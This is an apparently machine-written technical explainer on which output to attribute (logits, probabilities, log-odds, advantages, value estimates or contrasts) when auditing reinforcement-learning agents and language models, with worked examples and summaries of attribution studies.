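# Choosing what output to explain when auditing an agent's decision

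## What is an attribution, and which quantities can it explain?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's response to a particular input. An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to some number the model computed. The parts, or features, can be regions of an image, readings from a sensor, words in a prompt or earlier steps in a history. For a model that sorts pictures into categories, the number is usually the score of the winning category, and the choice rarely causes trouble. An agent, which takes a series of actions in an environment, offers more candidates. It computes a score and a probability for every available action, and often a forecast of how well things will go from here. Its developers may also have trained it against a second network that scores its behaviour. An auditor who wants to know whether a robot stopped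 for a safe reason has to pick one of these numbers, called the explained quantity or target, before running any attribution method.

### The numbers inside an agent

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this loop with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The physics of the room then produces the next state, and the loop repeats.

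The agent learns to maximise its return, the total of all rewards still to come. This total is usually discounted, so each further step into the future multiplies the reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on each of the next three steps adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

A policy, also called the actor, is the function that turns what the agent observes into probabilities over actions. When the policy is a neural network with a fixed set of actions, its last layer typically produces one raw score per action, called the action logit. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all actions. The probabilities are therefore positive and add up to 1. If there are only two actions, with logits of 7 and 6, their probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27.

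Three further quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define them together:

- The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.
- The state value V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action.
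- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better an action is than the state's value.

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest value, V(s) is the largest action value. The chosen action then has an advantage of zero and the other actions have advantages of zero or less, which matters in the example below.

These values are usually unknown, so agents work with learned estimates. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari video games. Each agent used one network as both the actor and the critic, the part that estimates value. In a game with n actions, the network's final layer had n + 1 outputs: n logits for the policy and one estimate of expected future reward.

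Training with human feedback adds another number, the score from a reward model. A reward model is a network that developers train on human or AI preferences to score responses, and then use to train a language model. The standard version, as Lambert describes it, takes a prompt and a complete response and outputs a single score. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the preferred one labeled, so that it scores that response higher. The difference between the two scores is the reward margin. In that second stage of training, the language model is the agent, the prompt is its state, and the entire response is usually one action.

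A reward model grades a finished response, while a critic forecasts at each point in the response how much reward is still to come. The two are easy to confuse because both can be language models with a small extra layer that outputs a number. Lambert notes that the critic's training targets typically shift as the policy changes, while the standard reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

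### Dividing one number among the features

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a definition that most later work follows. For a function F with a single output and an input x with n features, an attribution is a list of n numbers, each giving one feature's contribution to F(x) relative to a neutral reference input x′. The paper's argument for using a reference input starts from how people ordinarily assign blame. When we say that ice caused a fall, we compare what happened with what would have happened on dry pavement. The reference might be a black image for a picture, or a row of zeros in place of the words' numerical codes for text.

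An attribution therefore generally divides a difference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write this difference as f(x) − f(x′) and note that most methods whose scores add up split it. A method satisfies completeness when its scores sum to exactly that difference. A feature with the same value in the input and the reference contributes nothing to the difference, so complete methods of the kinds described below give it no credit.

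The function has to return a single number because a feature gets credit for pushing that number up or down. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 explanation methods that simulate taking features away are each defined by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to observe, and how to summarise the effects. The second choice is the explained quantity. It must assign one real number to every subset of features, but otherwise almost anything qualifies, including a prediction, a loss, or the activation of a single unit inside the network. They also remark that many papers had studied how to remove features, but only a few had explicitly considered which behaviour to explain.

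A policy outputs a list of probabilities, which an auditor can explain separately or together. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) explain each one separately in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, so an agent with six actions has six attributions in every state. (They also separate an agent's behaviour from its outcomes and from predictions of those outcomes, which matters when the return is the target.) Greydanus and colleagues instead altered part of the image and summed the squared changes in all the logits. This gives a single map per frame, in which a high score marks a region that matters to the policy. The map does not show which action the region favoured, or whether it counted for or against the action the agent took.

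Even after choosing one action to explain, an auditor must still choose which score to attribute. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that two explanations can concern the same output but attribute different scores, such as its logit and its probability. The question "Why did the model do this?" is therefore too vague for an attribution method to answer.

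### Four ways to compute the scores

The gradient of a number with respect to a feature is the rate at which the number changes when the feature changes slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a single backward pass through the network to compute the gradient of one category's raw score with respect to every pixel of a photograph, and took the size of each gradient as the pixel's importance. In a companion experiment, where they generated images to suit a category, they preferred the raw score to the softmax probability because a category's probability can rise just because the other categories' scores fall. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) shows that the same choice in gradient attribution can lead to radically different conclusions about a feature.

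The main weakness of gradients is that they are local. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it accounts for the output's entire change from the reference.

**Integrated gradients.** Their remedy is to collect gradients over the whole journey from the reference to the input. The method moves along the straight line between the two, averages each feature's gradient on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature travelled:

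creditᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the method is complete. In practice, a sum over points on the line replaces the integral, and 20 to 300 evaluations of the network are enough.

Perturbation is a more direct approach, which alters a feature and measures how the output changes. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores a feature as the output on the original input minus the output on the altered one. It is hard to remove information from an input without adding any. A grey square pasted over part of an image adds edges and a new colour, so Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small patch instead. If the patch contains the ball in Pong, the blur makes the policy less certain of the ball's position. They ran the procedure once with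 the logits as the target and once with the critic's value estimate, which gave two maps for each frame.

**Shapley values.** The fourth method comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Let the players join one at a time, record how much the payoff changes as each one arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each and another holds 2. Any two of them can form a majority and none can do so alone, so each party has a Shapley value of one third, whatever its size. As a formula, with n players and v(C) for the payoff of a group C, player i receives

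φᵢ = Σ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over all groups that leave i out. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only division that meets four conditions: the shares exhaust the payoff, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets nothing, and the shares in a weighted sum of games are the weighted sum of the shares.

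*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, applied the idea to model predictions by treating features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. This requires a convention for what the model outputs when a feature is "absent". The simplest, which Sarpong and Commey call the single-reference value, gives the absent feature its value in the reference input. Other conventions average over values from a dataset. Exact computation requires an output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so large models require approximation.

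### A robot that waits

A small invented case shows how much depends on the target. A delivery robot stands at a crossing and can wait or go. It observes two features: whether it carries valuable cargo (c) and whether a pedestrian is in front of it (p). Both are 0 in the reference input and both are 1 now. Its action values are

- waiting: 3 + 5c − p
- going: 4 + 5c − 3p

and it takes the action with the higher value. The four possible situations look like this.

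| Situation | Value of waiting | Value of going | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (reference) | 3 | 4 | go |
| Cargo only | 8 | 9 | go |
| Pedestrian only | 2 | 1 | wait |
| Both (now) | 7 | 6 | wait |

The robot waits exactly when there is a pedestrian. Cargo never changes its choice.

The Shapley credit for the state value, which for this robot is the larger of the two action values, is each feature's average contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added to the reference. With cargo first, the state value goes from 4 to 9 and then to 7, so cargo contributes +5 and the pedestrian −2. With the pedestrian first, it goes from 4 to 2 and then to 7, which gives the same contributions. The averages are therefore +5 for cargo and −2 for the pedestrian, which add up to the total change of 3. The same procedure works for any other target. The last two rows of the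 next table treat the action values as logits for a robot that chooses at random with softmax probabilities. Logarithms are natural.

| Explained quantity | At the reference | Now | Credit to cargo | Credit to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of waiting | 3 | 7 | +5 | −1 |
| State value | 4 | 7 | +5 | −2 |
| Advantage of waiting | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Waiting minus going | −1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
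| Log-probability of waiting | −1.31 | −0.31 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Probability of waiting | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 | +0.46 |

The robot waits because of the pedestrian, who lowers the raw score of waiting by 1 point but the score of going by 3. Cargo adds 5 points to each option, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. An auditor who reads only the credits for the value of waiting and the state value would report that cargo drives the robot's behavior and that the pedestrian, if anything, counts against stopping. Each credit would be correct, since cargo is why waiting is worth 7 rather than 3, but the report would be badly wrong about the robot's safety.

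"Waiting minus going" compares the robot's action with a contrast action, the alternative in the question "why did the robot do this rather than that?" The contrast action is obvious when there are only two actions, but with twenty the auditor has to choose it too.

The attribution method does not cause the gap between the rows. Integrated gradients, with c and p allowed to take values between 0 and 1, gives the same credits as the table for all six targets, and so does removing one feature at a time from the present situation. Only the plain gradient gives different credits. It assigns zero to both features for the advantage of waiting, because the advantage of the best action stays at zero under any small change.

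Trained agents show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues built a network with separate streams for state value and advantage, and computed gradient maps for each on the driving game Enduro. The value map highlighted the score display and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly blank when the road ahead was clear, and lit up when a car was immediately in front and steering mattered. They show only two moments from one game, so the example illustrates the difference between the maps but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

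Mapping separate outputs can also expose faults that don't show in an agent's performance. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, report that one of their Atari agents scored more than 3,000 points, in line with a comparable design, despite programming errors. They did not discover that only the advantage stream had learned until they mapped it and the value stream separately. The gradients in the value stream were strong but chaotic, and they traced two mistakes to that stream, a wrongly connected layer and a fault where the streams merged. They would probably have judged the agent sound if they had looked only at the advantage map.

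## Why do an action's logit, probability and advantage get different explanations?

The action an agent takes usually has the highest logit, probability and advantage. These three numbers still get different explanations, because an attribution measures how a single number changes with the input, and the same change in input affects each of them differently. The differences are easy to derive using gradients, and most of the results also apply to other attribution methods.

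An invented driving agent will serve as the example. It observes whether a pedestrian is ahead (P) and whether a car occupies the next lane (C), each 0 for absent and 1 for present. Its logits are

- braking: 1 + 5P
- changing lanes: 2 + 5P − 4C
- continuing: 4

On an empty road, the agent most often continues. When the pedestrian and the car are both present, the logits are 6 for braking, 4 for continuing and 3 for changing lanes, which give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

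### What the softmax subtracts

Write z_a for the logit of action a and p_a for its probability. The logarithm of the softmax formula is

log p_a = z_a − log Σ_b exp(z_b)

where the sum runs over all actions. When the input changes slightly, the second term changes by the sum of all the logit changes, each weighted by exp(z_b) / Σ exp(z). That weight is just the probability p_b. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the action's own logit gradient minus the probability-weighted mean of all the logit gradients:

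∇log p_a = ∇z_a − Σ_b p_b ∇z_b

A feature that moves every logit equally therefore gets no credit for an action's probability, which is why the delivery robot's cargo got none for the probability of waiting. A feature that affects only the other actions' logits does get credit. For example, the car in the next lane doesn't affect the logit of braking, so its attribution for that logit is zero. But it lowers the logit of changing lanes by 4 points, and the agent changes lanes with probability 0.042, so its attribution for the log-probability of braking is 4 × 0.042 = 0.17.

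The pedestrian's credit shrinks from 5 to 0.57. A pedestrian makes braking and changing lanes more attractive by the same amount, so braking becomes more attractive only relative to continuing. The table gives the gradients for these and four other targets when both features are present, with P and C allowed to take any value between 0 and 1.

| Explained quantity | Pedestrian | Car in next lane |
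|---|---|---|
| Logit of braking | 5 | 0 |
| Log-probability of braking | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Probability of braking | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Log-odds of braking | 3.66 | 1.08 |
| Braking minus continuing | 5 | 0 |
| Braking minus changing lanes | 0 | 4 |

Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores for generating images because of this influence of the rivals. The same influence is a reason to use probabilities when someone asks why an agent chose one action. The car is part of why this agent brakes, but the logit of braking does not depend on the car.

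### The part of a logit that no choice depends on

If the developers changed the driving agent so that rain added 10 points to all three logits, every exponential in the softmax formula would gain the same factor, e¹⁰. This factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the agent would drive exactly as before. But rain would rank above the pedestrian in the logit attribution for braking.

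In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) consider adding the same function g of the input to every logit. This leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g. Since g can be any function, a logit's gradient map can be changed arbitrarily without affecting the probabilities. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

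Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a network with this defect from VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activity in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then ran Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to build a coarse heatmap from a late layer. The logit maps highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, whether it showed a soccer ball or a dog, while the probability maps did not change. Further training would not repair the network, because the loss doesn't depend on the added term. They suggest that someone with access to a model repository could use this change to undermine confidence in a model, and that the same distortion might arise by accident.

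Logit maps of ordinary networks still look sensible, probably in part because of how the networks are trained. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits always sum to zero, so under plain gradient descent the average of the last layer's weights across the actions never changes. Training therefore can't directly build up a large component shared by all actions in that layer, although it doesn't remove one that is already there.

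Srinivas and Fleuret offer a different explanation. A classifier's logits also define an implicit model of what inputs from each category look like, and the logit gradient points in the direction that makes an input more typical of its category. In their experiments on image classifiers, training that brought this implicit model closer to the real data made gradient maps more structured and explanatory, and training that pushed it away made them less so. By analogy, a logit map for braking might partly show what braking situations tend to look like, rather than what made the agent brake in this one. Srinivas and Fleuret also warn against the common practice of checking a map by deleting its highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the logit falls. This check has the same ambiguity, so they recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

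Unlike logits, action values can't all be shifted by the same amount without changing what they mean. If an agent added 10 to the value of every action in the rain, it would predict reward it never receives, and training would correct the error. The part that all the action values share reflects how good the situation is. An attribution to the chosen action's value is therefore well defined, but it mixes how good the situation is with the reasons for the choice, and the situation can easily account for the larger part.

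### Probability, log-probability and log-odds

Once the softmax has removed the common part, it might seem not to matter whether an auditor takes the probability or its logarithm. For a gradient at a single input it hardly does. The two gradients are related by

∇p_a = p_a ∇log p_a

Every feature's score is multiplied by the same positive number, so the ranking doesn't change. In the table above, the pedestrian's score is 3.4 times the car's in both rows.

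The log-odds, log[p_a / (1 − p_a)], follow the same pattern. They compare the probability of the action with the probability of everything else put together, and

∇log p_a = (1 − p_a) ∇log-odds_a

Again, the scores change in size but keep the same ranking. The log-probability gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient when the agent is 99% sure of an action, and a thousandth when it is 99.9% sure. The log-probability can't rise above zero, so no feature can raise it much when the agent is nearly certain. A nearly blank map may therefore mean only that the agent was confident.

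The factor causes a problem when someone adds up scores from many predictions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found this in a related task, tracing a language model's answer to the training documents responsible for it. The standard approach sums log-probability gradients over all the tokens in a document (a token is a word or a piece of one). The trained model often predicts the tokens that state the relevant fact with confidence, so their gradients add almost nothing to the sum. The researchers taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents were responsible, and added distracting documents worded like the test questions. In one test with these distractors, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents. Switching to log-odds gradients raised this to 35%, and also counting only the ten highest-scoring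 tokens in each document raised it to 100%.

Yu and colleagues credited training documents rather than parts of an input, so their figures don't apply directly here, but the same arithmetic does. If an auditor adds up log-probability maps over an episode, the total would mostly describe the steps where the agent was unsure, because the factor for a step where it was 50% sure is 500 times the factor for a step where it was 99.9% sure.

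**Why the rankings differ along a path.** With integrated gradients, the agent's confidence changes along the path from the reference input to the actual one, so the factors p and 1 − p no longer scale every feature equally. A feature whose influence comes early on the path is scaled by different factors than one whose influence comes late.

Take a simpler agent that either brakes or doesn't. Its log-odds of braking are −5 at the reference and 3 at the actual input. Over the first half of the path a radar reading raises them from −5 to −1 and then has no further effect. Over the second half a camera reading raises them from −1 to 3. The probability of braking is 0.007 at the start, 0.27 in the middle and 0.95 at the end, which gives these credits:

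| Explained quantity | Radar | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of braking | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Log-probability of braking | 3.69 | 1.26 |
| Probability of braking | 0.26 | 0.68 |

The radar and the camera contribute equally to the log-odds, but the radar contributes more to the log-probability and the camera contributes more to the probability. All three results are correct. The radar raises the probability from 0.007 to 0.27, which multiplies it by 40, and the log-probability measures such ratios. The camera raises it from 0.27 to 0.95, which is a much larger absolute increase, and the probability measures absolute increases.

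Nguyen measured how much this matters in a language model, OLMoE-1B-7B. The model answered 120 questions from a public dataset in up to 16 tokens each. For each generated token, Nguyen used integrated gradients with an all-zero reference to attribute the token's logit, log-probability and probability separately to the prompt tokens. Only the explained quantity varied. The table compares the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

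| Pair of explained quantities | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The probability and log-probability agree least, even though their gradients would rank the tokens identically at any single input. The difference in their rankings must therefore come from the path. A likely reason is that a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the one it eventually picks probably starts with almost no probability. Attributions for the probability would then mostly reflect changes near the end of the path, while those for the log-probability would also reflect earlier changes.

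These correlations probably overstate the effect somewhat. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the selection can change abruptly as the input moves along the path. Integrated gradients can't account for these jumps. In a related test on 60 of the questions, the sum of the credits differed from the correct total by a median of 47%, even with 200 points on the path. Some of the disagreement between the rankings could therefore be numerical error, which might change the exact figures but doesn't affect the derivation.

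### The same subtraction in the advantage

The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), does for action values what the softmax does for logits. If a feature adds 5 to the value of every action, it also adds 5 to their average, and the advantage stays where it was. Since V(s) is the average of the action values weighted by the policy's probabilities, the gradient is

∇A_a = ∇Q_a − Σ_b p_b ∇Q_b − Σ_b Q_b ∇p_b

The first two terms have the same form as the log-probability gradient, with action values in place of logits. The third term appears because changing the input also changes the policy's probabilities, and therefore the average action value that is subtracted to get the advantage.

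For one family of agents, this third term disappears and the match is exact. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards an agent for keeping its options open. It adds a bonus of τH, where H = −Σ p_b log p_b is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how undecided it is, and τ is a constant called the temperature. In each state, the best policy maximises Σ p_b Q_b + τH. The solution is a softmax of the action values divided by τ, and the maximum it reaches is called the soft value:

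V_soft = τ log Σ_b exp(Q_b / τ)

Taking the logarithm of the policy then gives

log p_a = (Q_a − V_soft) / τ

The log-probability of an action is its soft advantage divided by the temperature. In the softmax version of the delivery robot, the temperature is 1, waiting is worth 7 and the soft value is 7.31, so the soft advantage and log-probability of waiting are both −0.31. For such an agent, attributions to the log-probability and to the soft advantage differ only in scale.

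The ordinary advantage equals τ(log p_a + H), so its map differs from the log-probability map by the entropy term's attribution. The two maps differ most on features that change how undecided the agent is. The identity is exact only when the policy is the softmax of those action values, so it holds only approximately for the many agents that train the actor and the value estimates as separate networks.

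As the temperature falls towards zero, the soft value approaches the largest action value, so the best action's advantage approaches zero. For an agent that always takes the best action, it is therefore more informative to explain that action's margin over the second-best one than its advantage.

**Separate streams for value and advantage.** The Enduro maps by Wang and colleagues were an early sign that this cancellation happens in trained agents, since the advantage map stayed almost empty until a car was close enough for steering to matter. Their design also contains a trap for auditors. The network adds the outputs of the two streams to get the action values, but the action values alone can't determine the split. Raise the state value by any amount, lower all the advantages by the same amount, and the sums are unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that a network with this freedom performed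 poorly, and considered two remedies. One subtracts the largest advantage from all of them, so that the best action's advantage is zero as it should be. The other subtracts their plain average:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − mean of A(s, b) over all actions b

The average was chosen because it made training more stable, even though V and A no longer have quite their original meaning. Averaging both sides of the formula over the actions cancels the advantages, so the value stream's output, V(s), is the plain average of all the action values, including those of actions the agent would never take. In a state with one good option and several disastrous ones, V(s) can be far from the agent's expected return.

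The raw output of the advantage stream has the same weakness as a logit. The network subtracts the average advantage, so adding the same function of the state to every advantage does not change its output. An attribution to the advantage is therefore well defined only after this subtraction.

### Rather than what?

Subtracting one rival action instead of an average gives the contrast between two actions. For logits the result has a simple meaning:

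z_a − z_b = log(p_a / p_b)

Subtracting one action's logit from another's cancels the part they share. In the same way, subtracting two action values cancels the state value, so the result always equals the difference between the actions' advantages. The gradient of the chosen action's log-probability is a weighted average of logit differences' gradients, Σ_b p_b (∇z_a − ∇z_b), where a is the chosen action, z is a logit and p_b is the probability that the agent takes action b. An auditor who explains the log-probability is therefore comparing the chosen action mostly with the alternatives the agent was most likely to take, whether or not those are the ones the auditor wants to ask about.

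The last two rows of the driving table show how much the comparison can matter. The pedestrian alone explains why the agent braked rather than continuing, while the car alone explains why it braked rather than changing lanes. An auditor who made only the first comparison might conclude that the agent ignores traffic beside it.

These contrasts take little extra computation. With gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values, a feature's credit for the difference between two outputs equals its credit for one minus its credit for the other. Subtracting one action's ordinary Shapley values from another's therefore gives counterfactual Shapley values, which divide the gap between the two actions' values among the features. Subtraction doesn't work for maps that discard the sign, such as those showing only the size of each gradient.

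Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied contrastive explanation to language models, where each possible next token is an option. When GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", an ordinary attribution mostly credited "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but thousands of other verbs would also fit. Explaining why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying" highlighted "dog", while using "walking" as the alternative highlighted "stop".

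They tested this on sentences where grammar determines which word should decide. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive maps generally found the deciding word better than ordinary maps did, particularly when it was far from the gap, and ordinary maps didn't always beat random scores.

In a user study, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 preferred, over 4,000 trials. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary map that multiplies each gradient by its input, and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The improvement was statistically significant but small. When the model had chosen the wrong word, which is often the case an auditor cares about, the students were right only about 52% of the time even with contrastive maps, close to chance.

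Yin and Neubig also compared each word in a set of common words with 10,000 alternatives, and grouped the alternatives by the evidence that separated them from the chosen word. Many of the groups made linguistic sense. For "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". The number of contrasts is enormous, but many seem to have the same explanation.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) compares a game-playing agent's chosen move with all the others. In its example, the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but the value of every move drops sharply if she is removed from the board, so a map of the state value or of the chosen move's value highlights White's queen. The paper's method, SARFA, scores a piece by removing it and combining two measurements.

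1. Convert the action values to probabilities with a softmax, and let Δp be the fall in the chosen move's probability. A piece that affects all moves equally gets about zero.
2. Leave out the chosen move, apply the softmax to the others, and measure how much their relative probabilities change. The measure is D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Set K = 1 / (1 + D), so that K is 1 when nothing changes and falls towards 0 as the change grows.

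The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is low if either one is low.

The first step is the subtraction from earlier in this section, which handles the queen example. The second step is more debatable. In the same position, removing Black's pawn on c6 makes bishop to b4 more attractive without changing the value of the move to b6, so Puri and colleagues treat the pawn as irrelevant. Yet the pawn is a good explanation of why Stockfish preferred b6 to b4. In the driving example, with logits standing in for action values, K is 0.77 for the pedestrian but only 0.48 for the car, because without the car, changing lanes would have a higher logit than continuing. The method lowers a feature's score when the feature mainly affects one alternative action, but a contrast with that alternative should reveal exactly such features. SARFA also depends on the units of the action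 values, since multiplying them all by 100 would make the softmax concentrate much more probability on the top action.

Their evidence comes mostly from people. Forty club-level players solved chess puzzles with or without maps, getting 56.7% right with no map, 72.4% with SARFA maps and 40.8% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues. For a third method, which uses the drop in the chosen move's value, the paper reports 24.6% but describes the maps as marginally better than none, so that comparison is hard to trust. The maps explained the solution to each puzzle, so a map that highlighted the right pieces was partly a hint. The result suggests that SARFA's maps focus on pieces that matter for the move, but it is weaker evidence that they describe how Stockfish chose it.

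SARFA's explanations change with the move being explained, even though it has no explicit contrast move. For the three best moves in another position, it highlighted the g7 pawn only for the queen move that protects that pawn.

When an agent has made a mistake, the correct action is an obvious choice for comparison. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used this comparison to study failures of small language models, including 300 failed runs on GAIA2, a benchmark of office-style tasks that an agent carries out by calling tools. They found the first wrong token in each run and looked for a replacement that would have put the run back on course. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to attribute the difference between the two tokens' logits to the inputs. This method passes a number backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs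 to each layer.

In one case outside GAIA2, a user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma anyway. The instruction about commas should have counted strongly against the comma in the contrast between the comma and the word "and". It clearly did in a larger model, but hardly at all in the smallest one. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern in the failures that could be explained.

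As a check, they masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another in 60 failures. The model stopped making the mistake every time, after an average of 1.7 masked tokens. The method covers only some failures. It needs a suitable replacement token, and they found none for 68% of the GAIA2 failures. The 17% they could analyse were mistakes that a single token could undo, and failures that build up over many steps may look quite different.

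Tan and colleagues also tested how much the choice of contrast mattered by trying three other plausible replacement tokens for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same. This is much more stable than the driving example, although 12 cases are very few. The explanations were probably stable because the replacements were all reasonable ways to continue, so much the same evidence separated each of them from the mistake. In the driving example, comparing braking with continuing is a different kind of contrast from comparing braking with changing lanes.

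### When the contrast makes little difference

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) uses a biography to show that the reasons for calling someone a dentist rather than an accountant can differ from the reasons for calling them a dentist rather than a surgeon. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) measured how much a contrast changes the explanation for biographies from the same collection, and found that the change was often slight. They trained nine language models of three types to sort the biographies into five medical professions, and compared the attribution for the predicted profession's logit with the attribution for its difference from another profession's logit. They did the same with descriptions of animals from eight classes. The table gives the range of rank correlations between the two attributions across the three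 sizes of each model type.

| Model type | Professions | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

On film reviews with only two labels, the correlation was above 0.99. People also gave similar answers to the two kinds of question. Annotators marked about eight words when asked why someone was a nurse and about four when asked why a nurse rather than a physician, but their agreement was about as high across the two questions as within each.

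The part that the logits share plausibly explains the pattern. If two logits have no common part, each is the negative of the other, so their difference is twice the first logit, and the maps for the logit and the difference must agree. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had a new output layer with one logit per label, trained only through the softmax, so there was little reason for a common part to develop. T5 writes the label as a word, so its logits come from a full vocabulary, where much of what raises one word's logit also raises many others. Explaining the contrast also changed the map most for T5.

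On that account, contrast should matter little for an actor with few actions whose logits were trained only through its probabilities, but a lot for an agent that chooses by action value, because all of that agent's scores include the value of the situation. No study here tests this prediction directly, but the chess and Enduro examples fit it.

Eberle and colleagues also found that RoBERTa's ordinary and contrastive maps were more alike when the model was more confident in its label (correlations of 0.6 to 0.73). The choice of contrast therefore seems to matter most in close calls, where a small change in the input could have led to another decision.

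## Does an agent's value estimate explain what it does?

A value estimate forecasts how much reward is still to come. Whether we can reasonably treat whatever raises that forecast as the agent's goal depends on how the agent uses the estimate when choosing actions. Many agents don't use it at all when choosing actions.

### When the value takes part in the choice

A Q-learning agent estimates the value of every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Anything that changes one action's value relative to the others can therefore change what the agent does. An attribution to the state value can still mislead, as in the example of the delivery robot's cargo.

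An actor-critic agent has a separate policy. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm of this kind, trains the agent by repeating four steps:

1. The actor plays for a while, and the training program records what it observed, did and received.
2. The critic predicts the return from each recorded state. Comparing this prediction with what followed gives an estimate of each action's advantage.
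3. The program makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far the policy can move at once.
4. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as "a learned measuring instrument" rather than a second agent. The critic's prediction shows whether a reward is a good result given how hard the situation is. After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic, so deleting the critic's output from a finished PPO agent would not change its behavior.

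Programs that search ahead, such as the chess and Go program AlphaZero, use both a policy and a value estimate. The policy suggests which moves to examine, the value estimate scores the positions they lead to, and the program picks a move from the results. The choice depends on the values of positions that might come next. The current position has the same value whichever move the program chooses, so even in these programs, an attribution to that value does not explain the choice.

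### Why the actor and critic respond to different things

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives an example in which an agent's value estimate and its choice of action depend on entirely different information. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns a reward for every correct decision, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part.

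Suppose that a correct decision earns 1 point and there is no discounting. A perfect agent with five parts left has a state value of 5, whether or not the current part is defective. Attribution to the value would therefore give all the credit to the number of parts left, while attribution to the action would give it all to the defect. If the agent could see only the number of parts left, which is all the critic needs, its best policy would be to reject every part, since rejecting keeps the episode going.

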